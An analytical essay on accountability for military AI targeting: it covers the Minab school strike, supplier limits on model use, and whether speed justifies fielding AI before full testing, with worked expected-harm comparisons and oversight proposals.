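If the magazine is right and the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. Striking on that evidence alone treats one wrong identification as no worse than nine missed militants, even before counting bystanders. Some commanders might defend that ratio, but it is much harder to defend lowering the score required for a strike because a unit has run out of targets. A shortage of targets does not make killing the wrong person any less bad. Commanders need discretion to respond to the facts of an operation,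 and a record of each change to the settings would show whether they had used it for that.

### Limits set by the supplier

The company that makes a model can also restrict its use. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for many military purposes but excluded fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

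Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do with data already for sale. It said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission.

The Pentagon replied that the law and accountable officials, rather than a private company, should determine how American forces fight. It said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or weapons that operate without human involvement, so it saw no need for the company to forbid them. Officials also worried about depending on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation.

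Anthropic's argument about reliability is strongest as a warning. A supplier often knows better than its customer where a model fails, and a commander needs to be told when nobody has tested it for a particular use. But the supplier doesn't know the military situation or what the forces would do without the model, so it can't easily weigh the two kinds of error in a given operation. A company may still refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong, as other companies do. Withdrawing a model from forces that already depend on it is more dangerous, because they would have to switch to their next best option without warning.

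The White House's memorandum of June 2026 addresses that danger. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The first measure is reasonable, but the second could backfire if suppliers come to fear that reporting a model's limitations will look like resistance.

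The dispute settled little about decision support, because Anthropic's two exceptions did not rule out the reported use of Claude to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, where people made the final decisions. Suppliers probably influence targeting more through ordinary engineering than through such exceptions, for example by choosing training examples and setting the score at which their software flags an object. If the buyer never asks about that score, the supplier has chosen the balance between missed threats and wrong identifications, perhaps without meaning to.

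It would be better to divide the work. Senior officials who answer to elected politicians could set a minimum weight for wrong identifications, such as counting each one as equal to nine missed threats. Commanders would estimate local conditions and could demand more certainty, but would need permission from above to accept less. For instance, a general might approve a weight of six for two days while launchers were firing on a city, and the system would log the change. Suppliers would have to disclose their software's default settings and the conditions in which they had tested it.

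### What each role needs to know

CSET groups the limits of decision support systems under three headings: the scope of the tasks a system can do, the data behind its conclusions, and how people and software perform together. Everyone involved needs some knowledge of all three, but the details they need depend on the decisions they make.

| Role | What they decide | What they need to understand |
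| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior official or minister | Whether to field the system, and the minimum weight on a wrong identification | How many deaths to expect from each kind of error, and which safeguards the risk rating relies on |
| Risk owner | Whether to accept the residual risk | Which hazards remain open, and what evidence closed the others |
| Commander | Where and when to use the system, and how much checking to require | How the operation differs from the tests, and what the unit will do if the system fails |
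| Operator | Whether to accept a recommendation | Where the software tends to fail, which sources it used, and how to reject its advice |
| Supplier | Which settings and updates to provide | How the forces use the model, and how each update changes both error rates |

CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an exam before they use a system, and that units renew their certification regularly. It also proposes a responsible AI officer in each unit, who would relay new guidance and report incidents, much as safety officers do for accidents. Unit officers like these would give the British RAISOs someone close enough to the operators to notice when a safeguard had stopped working.

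The Ministry of Defence wants training to include unusual cases that strain both the people and the software and force a return to older ways of working. Such training also matters because a unit that never practises its next best option will get worse at it, and its commander will then be less free to switch the AI off. For weapons, the US directive requires training that helps operators and commanders understand a system's limitations in realistic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

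Operators also need a practical way to disagree with the system. Members of the British ethics panel said that AI might narrow people's opportunities to influence its output, and that the ministry should give them ways to challenge it. If analysts can accept a recommendation with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, they will accept more recommendations when they are busy. A fairer design would require the same effort for both.

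Senior officials are the hardest group to train, because they have little time and may not want to admit what they don't understand. In the Alan Turing Institute's exercise, some dropped out of the discussion when it became technical. Another CSET brief, on how AI failures could escalate a crisis, recommends involving senior decision-makers as much as possible in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. An official could spend an hour deciding which targets to approve in 20 cases from a trial, and then learn which ones were wrong. That would probably teach them more about the trade-off than a slide giving the average accuracy.

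Officials who help develop a system may become attached to it. They should see it tested, but someone with no stake in the project should decide whether it passed.

### Who speaks for civilians?

Civilians near a target bear much of the risk but have no say in the decision. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 comes closest to giving them one. It requires teams to involve users in developing and testing a system, and a footnote defines users to include people affected by it. Read literally, the definition covers civilians near a target, but no army is going to involve them in testing.

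The directive also requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect people's well-being. Redress comes after the harm and depends on the military accepting that it made a mistake. The US military rejected the claim by Barakat, the farm labourer injured at Barisha.

The British ethics panel includes Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group concerned with the harm that weapons cause, but it only advises on policy. The panel held 11 meetings between its creation in 2021 and December 2025, when members asked to meet more often. In the United States, MIL-STD-882E gives a weapon's users, but not the people it might hit by mistake, a formal say before officials accept a serious risk. The Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm partly filled that gap until the administration ended it.

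An army could give one officer the job of representing civilians whenever it fields a targeting system or changes the system's settings. The officer would need access to test results and strike records, and the right to refer a decision to a higher level. Since the officer would depend on the military for promotion, outside inspectors should be able to examine the same records later.

The officer could not simply argue for fewer strikes, because missed threats also kill civilians who have no say in the decision. Suppose lowering the threshold is expected to save 30 people in a town within range of enemy launchers but kill three more people living near the targets. The officer should make sure that whoever approves the change sees both figures and knows which communities they refer to.

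## Why did known risks not reach the decision in the Minab school strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign in Iran, at least two missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. US records still listed the building as a military target, although an American analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 and the Pentagon's software had reportedly warned staff to re-check old intelligence.

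Airwars (2026) estimates that the attack killed 157 to 168 people, including 123 to 125 children, and injured at least 95. In April, the Minab prosecutor revised the death toll from 168 to a final 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Iranian officials had earlier told reporters that at least 175 people died. Iranian state media have also reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, but they may have mistaken the prosecutor's earlier total for a count of children. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although most news reports describe a girls' school.

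### What officials have confirmed

The Pentagon has published no findings, and nearly everything known about the cause comes from people who spoke anonymously. President Trump said on 7 March that the attack was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica, although the missile was a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. Defense Secretary Hegseth told a House committee on 30 April that the strike was still under investigation. Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, came closest to an admission on 19 May. His staff had spent a weekend checking 39 reported incidents of civilian harm, and he testified that only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike", but he would not say that the United States was responsible.

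According to The New York Times (2026), people briefed on the military's inquiry said in March that its preliminary findings were that US forces had hit the school by mistake, using outdated data. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which Michigan Public (2026) reported would include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent states that CENTCOM received the independent investigators' findings in April. An official said the later delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. But a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

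In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report on the strike until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News, an outlet hostile to the administration, repeats that account in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), and Common Dreams describes the same plan in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report is said to attribute the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

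### How the building stayed on the list

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the school painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted its walls blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found a local business listing and dozens of photographs of the children online.

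The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of possible targets. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, each entry has an organisation responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process thought either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff was responsible in this case. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

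The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its record. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

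The imagery used for the strike was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence, the entrances and the painted walls were already there by then, so old imagery is only part of the explanation. If the image was sharp enough, someone who compared it with the database entry might have questioned the entry.

The last known warnings came from the platform that staff use to develop targets. Three sources told CNN that the platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts could not update all the information before the attack began.

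The analyst's note was specific, but it never reached the people choosing targets. The alerts that reached the targeting staff reportedly concerned the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, it would have done little to help a busy officer decide which to check first. It isn't publicly known how many entries carried it, or whether the commander who approved the strike saw any of the alerts. A line such as "Last checked in 2019; changes reported since" would have given that commander a reason to hold off on striking the building.

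Some of the details still conflict. One person told the *Washington Post* that the approved target was described as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. A third said there was initially "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

### Three explanations

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the intelligence staff who compile target lists. Critics suspected AI in the days after the strike, but the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list built over decades, and the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The officials who described the preliminary inquiry to the *New York Times* also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

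The building's classification was out of date years before Maven, the military's AI targeting platform, helped plan the campaign, which is good evidence that the original mistake was human. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, since it can compare images and search the internet. This argument is much weaker, because it is about what software could have done if someone had given it the task, and the school was hit even though US forces had Maven.

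A second explanation is that the pace left too little time for checking. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the *Washington Post* that older targets may not have received a fresh review, given the speed and scale of the operation. CNN's account of the bypassed alerts also supports this explanation. But the building was struck within hours of the start of the war, so the rush must have come during the preparations, even though the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Hundreds of locations were added to the target set in the final weeks, which may have taken analysts away from the older targets.

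The third explanation, that the data systems were at fault, best accounts for what happened to the 2019 note. Similar failures happened long before current AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, outdated maps led the CIA to supply the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin". Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives two more examples, both US strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021.

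Staff shortages made this worse. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and only a handful of posts were restored during the war.

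These explanations are compatible, since poor data systems explain why the entry was wrong and haste would explain why nobody corrected it in time. Blaming "human error" adds little unless it identifies who should have checked the entry and what prevented them.

### Did AI play any part?

Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance while planners prepared the campaign, according to the *Washington Post*. No public evidence shows that it did any of this for the school. A former senior defence official told the newspaper that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

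Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) raises a more plausible possibility. If Maven imported the DIA's old classification without checking it, the software may have made an existing error look like the result of fresh analysis. An officer who saw the building on a ranked list might reasonably but wrongly have assumed that the ranking reflected recent evidence.

The "overreliance on AI" in the unpublished report could mean this, or that staff expected the software to catch outdated entries, or that the software nominated the school as a target. Each would need a different remedy. If the software nominated the school, its developers need to find out why. If staff misunderstood what the software had checked, the display should show the source and date of each classification.

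CNN's account of the alerts suggests almost the opposite problem, that people overrode correct warnings from the platform. Both accounts could be true if staff trusted the software's target list but ignored its warnings. It is unclear whether AI or an ordinary database function generated the alerts.

Comparing AI with human analysts would not have exposed this fault, because both would have used the same database. The AI may still have contributed to the strike by increasing the number of targets. If planners could have prepared only 100 targets for the first day instead of 1,000, they might have left this building out, or had time to check it. But Iran's navy was a priority, so the base might have been among the 100.

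### Would a slower process have caught the error?

More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new information. Staff had already reviewed the building several times, and another review against the same entry would probably have produced the same result. A recent satellite image or an internet search would have been much more likely to change that result.

Such a check could have been quick. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it took ten minutes per target and raised doubts about one target in ten. Twenty analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in just over eight hours, and 100 would have needed a closer look. The planners could have attacked the other 900 on schedule.

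| Option | Would it have spared the school? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review the building again using the same database | Probably not | Analysts' time |
| Check every old entry against new images and public sources | Probably | About a day's work for a small team, if the figures above are right |
| Attack the base but leave out buildings with old entries until someone checks them | Probably | Some real military buildings survive for longer |
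| Postpone the whole opening attack | Only if staff used the time for new checks | Possible loss of surprise |

The third option seems the fairest baseline. The attack hit at least six other buildings in the compound, so leaving one out would not have spared the base. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and delaying the whole attack might have lost that opportunity. But the building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so no such deadline applied to it.

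Under the earlier rule for choosing between an immediate strike and another check, if a wrong identification is nine times as bad as a missed threat and waiting would lose only 1% of real targets, an immediate strike is better only when the officer deciding is more than 99.9% sure. Boats, weapons or officers inside a building can leave once a war starts, so waiting might lose more of them. But even with the 30% loss in the earlier example, the threshold was about 97%. If one in 20 buildings with entries this old had changed use, an officer relying on the entry alone could be only 95% sure, which is below both thresholds. Nine is also a very low weight for an error that killed more than 150 people, and a higher weight would raise both thresholds.

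Even a short delay might have saved lives by chance, because the school was sending its pupils home when the missiles hit. One mother told reporters that the school called at 11:08 and that her husband arrived at 11:20, as a missile struck. Some other accounts put the attack earlier.

Automated checks could make this kind of review less work. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for people to examine. This would be a sensible use of AI, but it could fail as the alerts did if staff are allowed to dismiss its warnings for expediency. A safer rule would keep a flagged building off the strike list until a named person had resolved the discrepancy. Larry Lewis, the former US adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features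 that prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

The public record can't show how common this kind of error was. Investigators would need to check a sample of the other old entries, including those for buildings that US forces hit without attracting attention. Cooper's count of one incident is also disputed, since UN investigators concluded that a US missile killed 22 people at a sports complex and nearby homes in Lamerd, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

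### Was it a crime?

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in response to the preliminary findings that the strike broke the laws of war and "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". In its view, US forces clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. The strike would be a war crime only if someone acted deliberately or recklessly. The organisation called for publication of the findings, prosecutions where appropriate, and a congressional hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from fighters, including AI's role.

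Just Security's analysis considers the failure to verify the target and the attack on a civilian building to be separate violations, each on its face. The United States allows for reasonable, good-faith mistakes, but relying on a years-old entry is hard to call reasonable when satellite images showed a school. The analysis finds a war-crimes prosecution unlikely on the preliminary facts because nobody appeared to know that the building was a school. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic because prosecutors would not have to prove intent to hit a school.

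The reported alerts strengthen the case for dereliction, and perhaps for recklessness, if investigators can show who bypassed them. They are weaker evidence of intent, because someone could know that an entry was old without knowing that children were inside the building. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

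The later missiles raise a separate legal issue. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit, since the second missile reportedly struck a prayer room where children were sheltering. An injured teacher recalled that less than a minute passed between the first two hits. If that is right, there was almost no time to reassess, and what mattered was the earlier decision to aim several missiles at the building.

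Hegseth has said publicly that US forces "never target civilians". The criticism that they failed to check applies even if nobody meant to hit a school. Cooper described the school as "an active IRGC base" (Revolutionary Guard), but the satellite images show it had been separate from the base for about a decade. Human Rights Watch noted that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds at the time.

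Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their concern even if AI had no part in the error. US targets normally pass through intelligence staff, lawyers and a senior commander. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a wrong entry, only about 3% of wrong entries would get past all of them. But if all five relied on that same entry to identify the building, nearly every wrong entry would get through.

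## Does the risk of delay justify fielding AI before it is fully tested?

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the Iran campaign began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force. In a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

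The claim compares using a system now with using it later. Whether it is true depends on the size of the risk in each case, and the memorandum estimates neither. It also doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. That is the natural reading here, though in a document about bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices.

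### What the two memoranda require

The strategy memorandum set the 30-day target for deploying new models and created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory rules, including those on testing. Seven "pace-setting projects" must report monthly on how fast they deploy, and each had six months to produce a first demonstration by its intended users.

In a speech that month, Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). It is reasonable to count a slow test as a risk, since troops go without the system until the test ends. But testing also reduces risk, and an official who counts only the delay will always conclude that the test should be shorter.

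The strategy also bases future funding mainly on how much people use each AI system and on its "mission impact". Usage is a poor measure of quality because it rises both when software is good and when analysts trust it too much. Mission impact could account for wrong identifications if the office chooses to count them.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. But one of the memorandum's four "pillars" is assurance, which means that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, while a robust one also maintains its performance outside the conditions it was designed for. A detector that works in the desert but fails in snow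 could be reliable without being robust.

The White House gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. NSPM-11 sets no minimum level for any of the four qualities, so officials could comply with it after very different amounts of testing.

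### When is a test worth the wait?

Suppose a new system has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw that would do 50 units of harm, and that delaying it for testing would do 10 units of harm. (The numbers are invented.) Fielding the system now has an expected harm of 0.3 × 50 = 15 units. A perfect test would find any flaw in time for engineers to fix it, leaving only the 10 units from the delay. But a test that catches 60% of flaws leaves an expected harm of 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 = 6 units from missed flaws. Adding the 10 units from the delay gives 16, so fielding now is slightly better.

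More generally, let *p* be the chance of a flaw, *H* the harm it would do, *c* the share of flaws that the test catches and *D* the cost of delay. Testing first is better when:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*

In the example, the left side is 9 and the right side is 10. The test would have to catch more than two-thirds of flaws to be worth the wait. The table shows how easily the answer changes.

| Case | Field now | Test first |
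| --- | --- | --- |
| The test catches every flaw | 15 | 10 |
| The test catches 60% of flaws | 15 | 16 |
| The same test, but the delay costs 6 | 15 | 12 |
| The same test, but a flaw would do 100 units of harm | 30 | 22 |
| The test catches every flaw, but the chance of one is only 10% | 5 | 10 |

A policymaker who agrees with Hegseth about a particular system therefore needs estimates of all four quantities. The harm from delay is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how much better the AI is than the process it would replace. If the AI is no better, waiting does no harm. Much of the purpose of a test is to compare the two, so an official who skips it because delay would be too harmful is relying on an estimate that only the test could provide.

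The claim is also more plausible for some systems than for others. One pace-setting project, GenAI.mil, is meant to give commercial AI models to the department's three million staff. If a flaw in software that drafts routine letters would do 5 units of harm, the expected loss from fielding it now is 1.5, so even a delay that did only 2 units of harm would be worse. A flaw in targeting software could do far more harm, so the same rule may be wrong for it.

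### The case for speed

The existing process keeps making mistakes while officials test the AI. Suppose that process wrongly identifies five targets a month, and the AI, even with its flaws, would wrongly identify three. Delaying the AI for a six-month test would then lead to 12 more wrong identifications than fielding it immediately.

Supporters of fielding AI quickly also point to rivals. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* explains that officials now see delay as a strategic risk because adversaries are adding AI to their own forces. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, has argued that the department has historically used too little AI.

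Even a small chance that delay would lose a major war can outweigh every other harm in the comparison. If a delay raised that chance by one in 1,000, and losing would do 100,000 units of harm, it would add 100 units to the expected harm of waiting, ten times the figure in the example. But a flaw in a targeting or planning system might also help to start or lose a war. If fielding an untested system raised that chance by the same amount, the two additions would cancel out. Nobody can measure either probability well, so an official who counts one should also count the other.

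A third argument is that people learn more from using a system than from testing it. Hegseth's strategy calls for giving AI to operators and collecting feedback within days. No test range has the enemy's latest camouflage, and troops in the field may notice a problem the testers never thought of.

Learning through use can change the result of the worked example. Suppose users would notice half of all flaws after a tenth of the harm had occurred, and engineers would then fix them. The expected loss from fielding the system immediately would fall to 0.3 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 50) = 8.25, which is lower than the loss with a perfect test. Immediate fielding has the lower expected loss whenever users would notice more than about 37% of flaws that early.

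Early use seems likely to reveal the faults in many kinds of software. If a map freezes, soldiers will complain within the hour. A wrong identification is much harder to notice, because the strike destroys the building whether or not it was correctly identified, and most wrong strikes get far less attention than the one on the school in Minab. Learning through use is therefore a good argument for fielding logistics software early, but a weak one for targeting software unless the military follows up on a sample of its strikes.

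### Has testing kept up?

Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its old barriers, but they object that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. On 1 May 2026, the department increased the number of companies authorised to supply frontier models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry report no matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal support. If each company released a new model every two months, evaluators would have four to test every month.

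They also argue that skipping evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody knows how it fails, and then find ways to avoid using it. To show that models are unreliable, they cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current models, but the wide range between models is a reason to test each new one separately.

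They answer the argument about rivals by saying that military competition depends more on how broadly a force can integrate a technology than on who fields it first. If so, spending a month on testing is less of a disadvantage than people who call the competition a race suggest.

Some of Kane and Chaudhry's criticism of NSPM-11 goes too far. They write that it requires new models to be deployed within a month, but that target comes from the January strategy. They also write that it does not identify an office responsible for assurance, but it makes named officials, including the director of the National Security Agency, responsible for the standard testing methods. However, it doesn't specify who will test each new model or decide whether the model is ready, and they are right that it directs no funding for the work.

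The deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects was 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed it and has made no statement about the projects' status. The claim that it has made no statement seems too strong. DefenseScoop reported plans for a June demonstration of Swarm Forge, the drone swarm project, and Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the department chose 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that in late June the department launched Agent Network, which develops AI for battle management and targeting. These reports don't show that the projects met the deadline, though, because a launch is not a demonstration by users.

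If they did miss it, they did so even though a board could waive the rules. That suggests testing requirements were not the only thing holding them up, and that removing the requirements saves less time than Hegseth expected. The benefits of some systems may also be smaller than officials hoped, in which case delaying those systems would do less harm. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November that early results from the military services had in some cases not lived up to the hype.

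The department has meanwhile cut the office that checks whether weapons work. Congress established the office, called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of new weapons independently of their developers. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Hegseth said the reorganisation would save $300 million a year and help get weapons to troops faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

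The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, documented the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them.

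Staff who assess the programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, including some outside their expertise. They thought troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that by August the office had also taken all its public reports off its website.

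Hegseth ordered these cuts before the January strategy, and they affect weapons of every kind, so they are not evidence about how well anyone has tested Maven. But they show a problem with comparing fielding now to testing first, because cutting testers makes fielding now look better, just as cutting analysts makes an AI easier to approve. In the worked example, a test that catches 90% of flaws has an expected loss of 11.5, which is lower than the loss from fielding now. If staff cuts reduce that rate to 60%, the loss rises to 16 and fielding now becomes the better choice. A fair comparison would therefore use the testing that the department could reasonably pay for. If hiring more testers reduced the loss caused by delay from 10 to 6, even the test that catches 60% of flaws would be worth doing.

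Fielding a system early also makes it more important to monitor it afterwards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October, reported that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts.

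GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment and three did not know whether there would be any. Ten cases can't represent the whole department, and the survey dates from summer 2025, before the new strategy. But learning through use depends on someone collecting the errors, and three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would.

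### Options between waiting and fielding everywhere

Officials have options between keeping a system in the laboratory and giving it to everyone. They can field it in a few places, run it alongside the old process without acting on its output, or use it widely while staying ready to withdraw it. The table applies these options to the worked example, with an invented assumption for each.

| Option | Assumption | Expected loss |
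| --- | --- | --- |
| Field everywhere now | Nobody notices a flaw early | 15 |
| Test first | The test catches 60% of flaws | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Limited fielding during the test | The chosen units bear half the cost of delay, and a flaw would do 5 units of harm there | 5 + 1.5 + 6 = 12.5 |
| Parallel running | It catches 90% of flaws | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 |
| Reversible use | Monitoring catches half of flaws after a tenth of the harm | 8.25 |

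Limited fielding works best where troops badly need the system and its mistakes would do little harm. A navy might first use a new detector to spot missiles approaching its ships on the open sea, where there are few civilians. In October, the Pentagon began a pilot that uses AI to manage classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). A pilot limits exposure only if officials decide beforehand which results would justify expanding it, since it can otherwise grow just because people like it.

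In parallel running, the AI examines the same images as the analysts, but the unit acts only on the analysts' conclusions. Staff then compare the two sets of results. This both tests the AI against the current enemy and measures the baseline, and a mistake by the software harms nobody. However, the unit needs enough staff to keep the old process going, and it gets no benefit from the AI in the meantime. Staff also face a difficult choice if the software finds a launcher that the analysts have missed. They could reasonably ask an analyst to look at the image again, as long as they record that the two processes are no longer independent.

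Parallel running is especially suitable for model updates under the strategy's 30-day target. When a supplier releases a new model, the next best option is usually last month's model, so a short delay sacrifices only the new model's improvement over the old one. Suppose the update has a 10% chance of a flaw that would do 50 units of harm, a month's delay does 1 unit of harm, and running the new model in the background for that month catches 60% of flaws. Deploying immediately has an expected loss of 5 units, while waiting has an expected loss of 3, with 1 from the delay and 2 from flaws the testing misses. Hegseth's claim is therefore weaker for routine updates than for a system that replaces a slow human process. A month of background testing would also fit within the target.

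Reversible use has the lowest loss in the table, but only because we assume that monitoring catches half of flaws. If it caught one in ten, the loss would be 13.65 and parallel running would be better. Stopping use of a flawed system also doesn't undo the deaths it has already caused. To stop quickly, the military needs a rule for when to do so and staff who still practise the old process.

The January strategy supports reversibility in one respect, by requiring AI systems to have standard connections so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. But replacing a model is still slow. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's fast-tracked move of classified work to other models was still under way in September, more than six months after President Trump ordered agencies to stop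 using Anthropic's products. A commander who discovers a dangerous flaw during a battle can't wait six months, so the realistic fallback is an older model or the human process.

All these options work better if testers join a project early and test each version as it develops. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies partly reflect such practices for software and urgent purchases but largely omit them for major weapons and the middle tier of acquisition.

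### The British comparison

The UK Ministry of Defence also counts delay as a risk, but its project teams weigh that risk for each system, whereas Hegseth's memorandum applies one judgement to his whole department.

The two countries also send different problems to senior officials. In Britain, a use of AI with a high risk rating goes up to a senior civil servant or a minister. Under Hegseth's strategy, the Barrier Removal Board refers obstacles upwards for immediate resolution, and an office that refuses a request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. A British team therefore has to explain why a risky project should go ahead, while an American official has to explain why a project should wait. (American autonomous weapons still need their separate senior review, unless the revised directive changes that.)

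It isn't clear that the British process leads to better decisions, because there is no published example of a project that it delayed or stopped. An army could combine the two approaches by requiring the same senior official to see the expected harm from a flaw and from waiting, with the evidence for each.

The Pentagon is still setting short deadlines. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on new guidance for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The command's leaders could apply the combined approach from the start by first deciding what evidence a system needs and then setting its fielding date.
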